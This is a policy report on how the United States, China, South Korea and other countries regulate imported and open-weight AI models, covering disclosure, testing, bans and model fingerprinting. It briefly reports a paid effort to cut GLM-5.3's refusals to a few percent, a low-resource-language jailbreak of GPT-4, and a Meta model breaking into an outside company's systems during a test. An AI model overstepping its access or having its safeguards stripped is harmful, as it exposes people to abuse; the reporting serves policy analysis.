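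Distillation can still affect safety indirectly. If it helps Chinese developers catch up faster, defenders have less time to fix software before a dangerous model's weights become public. A developer can also copy a closed model's abilities without the filters and account checks around it. But those risks depend on what the new model can do and how its developer releases it, so a government would have to test the model to assess them.

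### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

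The three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The committees called the three companies illustrative examples, so the report cannot show how typical these companies are. Some of its evidence is in a classified annex.

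| Finding | Some of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese open models are already common in the American economy and hard to track | Records from three companies; 41% of downloads from the main website for open models |
| Price, flexibility and performance drive adoption, and American open models do not compete well enough | The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
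| Much Chinese progress comes from American models and data | The September advisory; press reports of American firms selling training data |
| China uses open release to make other countries dependent | State funding, low prices and new licence terms for large customers |
| The risks are growing | Tests of GLM-5.3; studies of insecure code on political subjects |

The evidence of adoption is strong for the three companies because they supplied it themselves. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

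Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. This supports the claim that the use of Chinese models is hard to track, since there are no invoices, and a government could not stop it by banning payments. The committees accepted that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

Anysphere provides the best case for requiring disclosure. It built Composer 2, which it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere is an American company and could have disclosed this itself, so a disclosure rule could bind it without Moonshot's cooperation.

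The evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models is weaker. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company that routes work between many models can replace one much more easily than a rural carrier can replace the Huawei radios on its towers.

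Companies could still become more dependent on Chinese developers. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Chinese export limits could cut companies off from newer models.

On safety, the committees cite a test in which someone spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. This serious weakness comes from the model's open release, and the test does not show that an equally capable American open model would be harder to alter. The committees also found a Chinese military tender from July that required DeepSeek's model in a cyber training facility. The tender proves that the Chinese military wants to use the model, but not that a copy on an American company's server is dangerous to that company's customers.

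Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically driven. In August, they told Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) that the lawmakers wanted to curb Chinese models and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations from the committees. They want an American programme for open models, regular tests of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" so buyers know which models a product contains. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

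The evidence most directly supports the bill of materials, since both the committees and Cursor's customers had trouble finding out which models were running. The bar on federal contract work would extend the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to all Chinese models and the whole government. Airbnb could still use Qwen to serve its guests, but a company that wanted federal contracts could not use Chinese models for that work.

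### Do American safety rules reach Chinese developers?

The federal government has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it apparently excludes open-weight models. Little else about the programme is public. Bot Mutiny reports that the government refused to release a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026 in a freedom-of-information case.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion of open-weight models from the review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association to defend open models after officials suggested restrictions on Chinese ones. The exclusion also covers American open models, so Chinese developers escape the review because their models are open, not because of their nationality.

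MacCarthy notes that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Oddly, the newer model would escape the review because its weights would be open, even though Meta could no longer switch off every copy if it misbehaved.

CAISI can test a Chinese open model without its developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but such a test does not oblige the developer to change anything. Joining the voluntary review might not oblige it to either. MacCarthy argues that the threat of export controls makes the programme voluntary in name only, but that threat gives less reason to comply to a company like Z.ai, which is already on the Entity List. He wants the United States to admit a model to its market only if it complies with American safety rules, whether the model is open or closed, foreign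 or domestic.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for foreign developers or open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release well. Chinese developers mostly fall outside its main duties because of two thresholds.

The law covers only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the formula in the previous section, a developer would have to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on about 417 trillion tokens to reach it:

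10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 4.17 × 10^14 tokens

The initial training of DeepSeek's V3 used about one-thirtieth of the computing power set as the threshold in California's law. Newer Chinese models may come closer to the threshold, since the law also counts later training, but outsiders usually cannot check the total.

The main duties then fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about $105 million, roughly a fifth of that amount, so the company would not have these duties in 2026 even if GLM-5.3 had passed the computing threshold.

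The $500 million revenue threshold does not exempt every Chinese developer. Alibaba earns far more than that. DeepSeek's position is less clear because the law counts affiliates' revenue, which might include High Flyer's.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a small laboratory in Beijing that crossed the computing threshold and ignored the law would not face them.

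#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold for its main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, if their models were "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the change to a revenue threshold, which brought the law closer to California's.

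That change matters for Chinese laboratories, which can spend heavily on training while earning little. The House committees say the leading ones are running large losses with state support. A spending test could have covered such a developer before it became profitable, although New York would have needed reliable figures from China to apply it.

Both laws would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no American assets. Enforcement would be easier against Alibaba because it has American offices and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. If Alibaba trains a Qwen model with more than 10^26 operations and releases it in California, the company will face the same safety framework requirement as OpenAI.

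## How do China, South Korea and other countries treat imported AI?

China keeps foreign chatbots out unless they meet its domestic rules. South Korea lets them in but wants the larger companies to appoint a local representative to answer for them. Australia and Taiwan have restricted which AI their officials may use. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked an American chatbot for a few weeks over a specific harm. Many other countries import nearly all their AI and have no law written for it.

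### China

A foreign company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the same 2023 measures as a Chinese company. OpenAI, for example, would have to put ChatGPT through the same security assessment and register it.

Article 20 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) allows the internet regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese law. In practice, this means blocking it. An API counts as a service under the Interim Measures, so a foreign developer can't avoid them by supplying a Chinese app instead of running its own.

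The Library of Congress (2023) notes that Article 20, which provides the blocking power, was new in the final version, which also dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A blocking power is more useful than a fine when the company has no assets in China. Berlin's privacy commissioner had no such power over DeepSeek and had to ask Apple and Google for help.

American companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI has blocked API access from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau since July 2024. Anthropic blocks users in China, although they can still get in through a VPN or proxy service, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Anthropic also refuses to serve foreign companies owned by Chinese firms, as *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports. Google does not offer Gemini on the mainland.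 The three companies' chatbots would therefore not be officially available there even if Beijing stopped blocking them.

#### The trade in access to Claude

Many Chinese developers want American models anyway, mainly for coding, and resellers sell them access. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and Telegram offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. They kept prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits, splitting subscriptions among dozens of users, or paying with stolen cards.

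Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, reached Claude by other routes, using overseas entities and cloud services. By September, researchers had counted at least 10,800 relay servers that hide Chinese users' locations, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that the trade in access to Claude was still growing in October.

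In 2024, the regulator punished several website operators for offering ChatGPT without authorisation. In June 2026, the country's main intelligence agency, China's Ministry of State Security (2026), warned in *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* that some resellers keep customers' data and sell it to other developers for training. Others charge for a leading model and supply a weaker one, or plant malicious code that steals passwords. Some send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose trade secrets or even state secrets.

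European and American officials have much the same worries about DeepSeek's app, but most of the ministry's complaints concern the reseller. A programmer in Chengdu who buys Claude this way has to trust an anonymous reseller as well as Anthropic, which never agreed to serve him. The American and Chinese restrictions helped create this risk by preventing him from buying from Anthropic directly.

The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive details from their prompts. It did not name or ban any American model. TechRadar's description of a Chinese crackdown on Western models therefore goes further than the notice.

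#### The Claude Code alert

A month later, a vulnerability database linked to the industry ministry published a warning that Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, contained a "backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. The warning applied to versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

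Anthropic has acknowledged part of this. Thariq Shihipar, an employee, wrote that the company began an experiment in March to catch unauthorised resellers and protect its models from distillation, and that it had already planned to remove the feature. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code. That explains why the company wanted to identify these users, but not why it did so without telling them.

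"Backdoor" is a strong word for it, though, because the term usually means a hidden way into a system, and the database described a feature that secretly sent information out. The feature was also part of the program on the user's computer rather than trained into Claude's weights, so people could inspect it and Anthropic could remove it with an update.

China's security alert told companies to drop Claude Code (Constantin, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, 2026) or upgrade to a version without the alleged backdoor (China Economic Review, *China issues security alert over Claude Code*, 2026). The alert is therefore narrower than the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek, which covers every version. Alibaba went further than the alert by banning Claude Code at work from 10 July, a decision it made several days before the alert came out. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using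 Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) attributes the ban to the company, not the state.

#### Foreign weights inside China

The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public, so a carmaker in Shanghai could run a foreign open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, for its own engineers without filing anything. The Chinese government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Alibaba's model-sharing site, ModelScope, carries American open models.

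The carmaker would need to file if it put the same model into a public chatbot. Under the technical standard of February 2024, companies that built a public service on someone else's model were also supposed to use one that was already registered, which made unregistered foreign weights a poor choice.

Chinese regulators have been checking registration more closely since April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against abuses of AI. By July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, and Huawei had added a registration check to its app store, according to the regulator's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign covers both Chinese and foreign products, and the regulator gave no separate figure for foreign ones, so the total does not show whether American models were singled out.

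### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the media called it the world's first comprehensive national AI law, and it is meant to promote the Korean industry as well as make AI trustworthy. The act applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or people in Korea. Foreign chatbot companies, like Korean ones, therefore have to tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI and label what their systems generate.

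The act imposes duties on businesses that develop AI or build it into products or services, but not on people who only use those products.

#### Who needs a Korean representative

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of these tests in the government's implementing decree:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year.
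- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The representative handles the company's safety reports and its dealings with the science ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. This goes a little further than the EU's AI Act.

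The revenue tests could apply to a fairly small laboratory. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below the first threshold but roughly 15 times the second, so the company would probably need a representative if most of it came from AI services. A developer that earns almost nothing and only publishes weights could stay below all three thresholds, however many Korean companies use its models. Downloads are not daily users, and the developer cannot count the people who use a copy on someone else's server.

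That is a large gap because South Korean developers rely so heavily on Chinese model weights. The act does cover many of these models indirectly, by regulating the Korean businesses that adapt them and offer them to others. For example, a Seoul company that sells a customer-service assistant built on Qwen has to meet the transparency rules itself, whether or not Alibaba has a representative.

#### Small fines and a grace period

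The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, for companies that fail to appoint a representative, fail to tell users about generative AI or ignore an order to correct a violation. That is negligible for OpenAI or Alibaba, and for some small developers it might be less than the cost of a representative. The EU AI Act's maximum for a small developer is several hundred times higher.

The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, except perhaps in the most serious cases. A foreign company could therefore ignore the act until late January 2027 with little risk of a fine. The privacy commission was a greater risk to such a company, since it had already persuaded DeepSeek to suspend its app.

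The act's safety duties for the most powerful models begin at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in California's law, and a model must also meet other conditions. When the act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world qualified. Even with a lower threshold, the act would have done little to stop the autumn's attacks on Korean financial companies, because the attacker was not offering AI to anyone and so the rules for AI businesses did not apply to him.

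### Australia and Taiwan

Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems on 4 February 2025. The secretary of the Department of Home Affairs issued a binding direction under the government's protective security rules after finding that DeepSeek's products posed an "unacceptable level of security risk". Departments had to find and remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices, and stop staff from installing them again.

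The department was concerned that DeepSeek collects a lot of data and that a foreign government could order the company to hand it over in ways that conflict with Australian law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the government's approach was the same for every country and depended on risk. In practice, a company's country of origin affects that risk, because some governments can demand data more freely than others.

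Private citizens and companies in Australia may still use DeepSeek. A nurse in Perth can have the app on her own phone, and an accounting firm in Sydney can run V4-Pro on its server, subject to the usual privacy law. The direction also does not automatically bind government-owned corporations such as Australia Post.

A few days earlier, on 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, citing leaks and the transfer of data across borders. On 3 February, the premier confirmed a government-wide ban. Officials also raised concerns about political censorship in the model's answers and possible copyright violations in its training data.

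Taiwan's ban covers more people than Australia's because it includes public schools and state-owned companies. The government had already restricted Chinese technology in the public sector for years. In 2025, legislators wrote the general ban on products that endanger national cybersecurity into the Cyber Security Management Act. Private users may still use DeepSeek, but in November 2025 the National Security Bureau examined five Chinese chatbot apps and advised the public to avoid them.

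Taiwan objects to Chinese AI, not to imported AI in general. Its state-backed language model, TAIDE, is based on Meta's Llama weights. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a Taiwanese ministry has much stronger reasons than an Australian one to keep its files away from Chinese companies. It also has more reason to care how a model answers questions about Taiwan's status.

It is less clear how far either ban extends to model weights. Running DeepSeek on a department's own server would resolve most of the concern about data but not Taiwan's concern about censorship, and the copy would still be a DeepSeek product. It is harder to say whether a ban would cover an Australian software company's product that contains an altered DeepSeek model.

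### Indonesia and Malaysia

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, because users were making sexual images of real people with it. Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments wanted xAI and its sister company X to stop such images before the service returned.

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Indonesian rules already required online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, so the government did not need an AI law to act.

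Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, on 3 and 8 January. The companies responded mainly by pointing to their system for users to report harmful content. The regulator considered this inadequate because a victim could report an image only after someone had made it, so it restricted access until the companies put effective safeguards in place.

On 9 January, X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, which reduced how many people could misuse it. On 14 January, the company said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from creating such images where they were illegal.

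Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after 22 days, when X sent a letter listing its new measures. Indonesian officials said they would check the measures and block Grok again if the violations continued.

These blocks were much faster than the Italian consumer case against DeepSeek, which took more than eight months from the first notice to binding commitments, and they had a clear condition for ending. But they probably weren't the only reason for the changes, since British, European and Californian authorities were pressing the companies at the same time. The safeguards were also incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented.

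People could get around the blocks with a VPN. The blocks also didn't affect open-weight image models, which can make similar pictures on a home computer, though making or sharing such pictures may still be illegal.

Both governments blocked Grok for one kind of harm and left ChatGPT and DeepSeek alone. Neither treated Grok's American origin as the problem. A domestic chatbot that did the same thing would have caused the same harm, but the authorities could have fined its owners or taken them to court instead of blocking it.

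### Countries that import their AI and have no AI law

Open weights let developers in countries without a large AI industry adapt foreign models to local languages. Ugandans speak more than 40 languages, most of which have too few speakers online to get much attention from foreign companies. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, built two models called Sunflower, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on text in Ugandan languages. The models cover 31 languages, and Sunbird reported in 2025 that they understood most of these better than the leading closed models did.

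Sunbird could not have afforded to train a model like Qwen3 from scratch. Training an existing model further costs far less, and the result belongs, at least in practice, to the people who did that work. A clinic or a farmers' organisation can run the smaller model offline on a fairly modest computer. A ban on Chinese models would reduce Uganda's choices without giving it a domestic alternative.

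Uganda has no dedicated AI law, but its ordinary laws still apply. In July 2025, its data protection office ordered Google to register after four Ugandans complained about how the company handled their data. The office could make similar demands of a foreign chatbot company, though the company might well ignore them.

Testing is harder to replace. Uganda has no equivalent of CAISI or AISI, and Kenya was the only African member when governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. But Uganda can use some foreign test results as they are. If CAISI finds that GLM-5.3 can break into a computer, that is also true in Uganda, because the software is the same.

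Findings about what a model says or refuses apply less reliably across languages. Political slant varies with the language of the question, so tests in Chinese or English don't show what a Qwen model would say in Luganda. Refusals can also fail in less common languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. GPT-4 is now old, but it was an American, closed model, so the problem is not confined to Chinese or open models. Someone who speaks the language has to run the tests, and Sunbird's staff are better placed to do that for Luganda than anyone in Washington or London.

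### The United Kingdom

Britain, like Uganda, has no general AI law, but it has far more capacity to test models. AISI tests foreign models but can't order their developers to change them, so its findings have an effect only if someone else acts on them.

Other British regulators apply existing law to AI. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over sexual images generated by Grok, two days after Indonesia blocked the chatbot. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to restrict access. These powers apply to social networks like X, because the act was written mainly for services where people share content or search the web. When the investigation began, the act largely did not cover chatbots that only exchange messages with their user.

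The table compares how these countries treat imported AI.

| Country | Trigger | Tool | Who is bound | Are downloaded weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A public service that breaks Chinese rules | Registration and blocking | Providers of public services | Only in a public service; in-house use is exempt |
| South Korea | AI business that affects Korean users or the Korean market | Transparency rules, local representatives and small fines | AI developers and businesses that offer AI products | Yes, if a business offers them to others; private use is exempt |
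| Australia | Security risk to the government | Ban on DeepSeek's products | Federal departments and agencies | Probably, on government systems |
| Taiwan | Risk to national cybersecurity | Ban on DeepSeek | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Probably, on public-sector systems |
| Indonesia | Sexual images of real people | Temporary block | X and xAI, through network operators | No |
| Malaysia | Sexual images of real people | Notices, then a temporary block | X and xAI, through network operators | No |
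| Uganda | Breach of general law, such as data protection | Orders from existing regulators | Companies that handle Ugandans' data | No, only the personal data that companies process with them |
| United Kingdom | Breach of existing law | Testing, fines and court orders | Companies under each existing law | AISI can test them, but no general AI law covers them |

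## What can a government still do once the weights have been downloaded?

A government can't get downloaded weights back, but it can regulate the domestic companies that host, adapt, sell and use them. Such rules can make businesses more careful and give some injured people a company to sue. They do much less against criminals who run their own copies.

Suppose Alibaba publishes a Qwen model on Hugging Face. An American cloud company copies the weights and sells access to them. A start-up in Denver trains the model further on banking documents and names the result Teller. It sells Teller to a bank in Ohio, which uses it to answer customers' questions and help decide on loans. The bank may not know that the model was originally Chinese.

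Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere sells through Cursor, was built in much the same way. Anysphere trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of code, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot said the arrangement ran through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's launch materials did not mention Kimi, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. An American disclosure rule could have applied to both Anysphere and Fireworks.

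### Hosting sites and clouds

Once Alibaba has published the weights, pressure on the company mainly affects its later models. The EU's recall power has the same weakness because it binds only the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore describes customer checks and usage monitoring at the sites that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining controls.

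Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model or to check the identity of people who download the most dangerous models. It could also make the site scan uploads for malicious code, which would protect users wherever a model came from. A model download often includes configuration files and programs as well as weights, and TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers software that could let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's machine.

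Removing a model from a hosting site would not affect existing copies. Anyone who had one could upload it to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or hand it over on a disk. Identity checks can also be bypassed, since one approved user can pass the file to others.

A cloud company has more control over how a model is used if it runs the model itself and sells access through an API. It can see the requests, so a government could require it to filter them, keep records and close abusive accounts. That would restore some of the system-level safeguards that the open release removed. A company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has installed, but the government could still require it to verify who rents large amounts of computing power and to help police trace an attack.

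Criminals could avoid both sets of rules by using a foreign cloud, a hijacked account or their own hardware. But their own hardware may not be enough for the largest models. Even if each weight takes up only half a byte after heavy compression, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. Cloud rules can therefore do more about the largest open models than about small ones.

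### The company that sells the product

The Denver start-up chose Qwen, trained it further and put its own name on the result. A government could require the company to disclose the base model and test the finished product, including any safeguards that the extra training may have weakened.

Anysphere may well have changed Kimi enough to become the altered model's provider under the EU AI Act's one-third rule. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a Cursor employee's estimate that about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining, the long first stage of training, came from the Kimi base. If computation was split the same way, Anysphere used about three times as much as went into the Kimi base. The Denver start-up, which trained Qwen only on some banking documents, would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

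Product liability does not depend on a computing threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that under the EU's new rules, a company that puts its name on a product or substantially modifies it counts as a manufacturer and is liable for defects even if it was not at fault. If the start-up sold Teller in Europe, an injured person could sue it over a defect that began in Qwen's weights. Open licences usually disclaim any warranty, so the start-up would probably bear the loss itself, which gives it a good reason to test Qwen before building on it. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploaded an altered Qwen would not be liable.

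These rules would not help most bank customers. They don't cover wrongly refused loans, so the applicant would have to rely on banking, discrimination or consumer law. A patient harmed by a faulty medical product would have a much better claim, provided the seller had the money or insurance to pay. US law is less settled on whether software counts as a product.

### Banks and hospitals

Bank regulators can ask questions about Teller without knowing anything about Alibaba. So far, American regulators have issued guidance but few firm requirements. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, worked with two other agencies to revise its guidance on models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance covers products from outside suppliers but excludes generative AI and AI agents, and banks face no criticism for ignoring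 it.

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. It bases risk on what could go wrong and how much freedom the system has, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has a section on suppliers, but it doesn't create new supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI in general, which it took from an executive order.)

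Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, also have a new set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use. During an ordinary inspection, an examiner could ask the Ohio bank which model Teller contains. If the bank didn't know, it would have a strong reason to ask the start-up, and to buy from someone else if the start-up refused to answer.

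Stricter rules apply in hospitals when software counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the manufacturer to control the design, handle complaints, correct faults and report certain problems after the sale. These duties apply whether the product contains Qwen or gpt-oss. They generally don't apply to software that only schedules appointments, or to a doctor who asks a model for advice on a personal laptop.

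### Recording which model a product contains

With an inventory of the product's parts, the bank would know what it had bought. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an inventory for AI should contain. Teller's inventory would name both Alibaba and the start-up as producers, and give the model's version, its licence and the earlier model the start-up built it from. It would also cover the training data, the system's other software and its security controls.

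The G7 list is voluntary, but it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA had already said in 2023 that software inventories should include AI models, as reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

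Governments could make inventories much more common by refusing to buy AI products without one, which is close to what the House committees recommended. A start-up that prepared an inventory for a federal agency could easily give the same document to a bank. Companies that never sell to the government could ignore the condition, so a general disclosure law would reach further.

Information can also get lost as a model passes from one company to another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard template to address this. If four companies in a row each pass on a complete record nine times out of ten, the last buyer gets a complete record only about two-thirds of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66).

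#### What a file hash can prove

The G7 list also includes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same hash, and the chance that a different file would match it by accident is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77.

If researchers found a dangerous flaw in one release of Qwen, a company could compare hashes to check whether it had that release and whether anyone had tampered with its copy. But it would need the file to calculate the hash. A company that used Qwen only through a cloud provider's API would have to record the hash as unknown unless the provider supplied it.

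Comparing two models' hashes doesn't show how similar the models are. If someone changes one weight out of billions, the model behaves almost exactly as before, but about half the bits in its hash change. Every compressed version of GLM-5.3 has a different hash from the original, and Teller's hash would differ from Qwen's.

A list of official hashes can miss even a well-intentioned user's copy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in 千龙网's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026) that the company investigated its break-in using a derivative of the Chinese model, redistributed by Nvidia. A government that banned Chinese models would have to decide whether the ban covered Nvidia's version.

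### Recognising an altered model

Researchers have two main ways to trace an altered model to its base. A watermark is a hidden mark added to the weights before release, so an American regulator would need Alibaba's cooperation to trace Alibaba's models this way. A fingerprint relies on features the model already has.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) asked each model the same 250 questions and recorded which words its internal calculations favoured shortly before it answered. They then divided the number of words two models shared by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no words.

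| Relationship between two models | Overlap | Overlap after correcting for vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Further trained from the same base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Otherwise related, from the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The fingerprint clearly separates related models from unrelated ones, but shared training data can make models look as if they share weights. A start-up's model, trained from scratch on the same data as Qwen, might match Qwen more closely than a model another company had adapted from Qwen.

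Wu and colleagues also tested five models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The true base model was always among the top two candidates, with an average rank of 1.8, which means it came first once and second four times. That is accurate enough to help an investigator narrow the search, but not to prove a violation.

After heavy compression, a model's overlap with the original was 0.82 to 0.85, while the highest overlap between two different models was 0.81. The method worked, but with little room for error. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the bank wouldn't have if Teller ran on the start-up's servers.

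*Stemma* (2026) needs only a model's answers. It sorts them into a fixed set of choices and looks for patterns that a derivative is likely to inherit from its base. *Stemma* reports better results than earlier methods across several model families and kinds of alteration. Regulators can study an open model's original weights as closely as they like, which gives them an advantage here. With a closed model, usually only the developer can do that.

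A seller can try to hide a model's origin by altering it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that people can retrain a model, remove some of its weights, compress it or rearrange its parameters while keeping most of its abilities. The paper's method compares how models process information from one stage to the next, and by that measure derivatives stayed close to their source. No method is yet guaranteed to catch every disguise, so a disclosure law would need penalties for lying as well as technical checks.

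### Would restrictions push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restrictions can make AI harder to supervise. If a government limits access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, some people will use unapproved copies, rely more on foreign clouds or move to providers outside Western rules. In many poorer countries, open weights are also the only affordable way to adapt advanced AI. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

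- American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. This proves that some buyers will evade export controls, but it concerns scarce hardware, and the smugglers were caught.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That growth happened while open models were legal and easy to get, so it can't show what people would do under restrictions.
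- In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. This comes closest to the point, but one employee is enough to put an organisation in that group, and the rules were the employers' own, not laws.

None of this compares how people used open models before and after a restriction. Gomes also cites a move to foreign APIs as evidence but gives no figures for it.

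Gomes compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s. Both are easy to copy. But encryption runs on almost any computer, while the largest models need expensive machines that are harder to hide.

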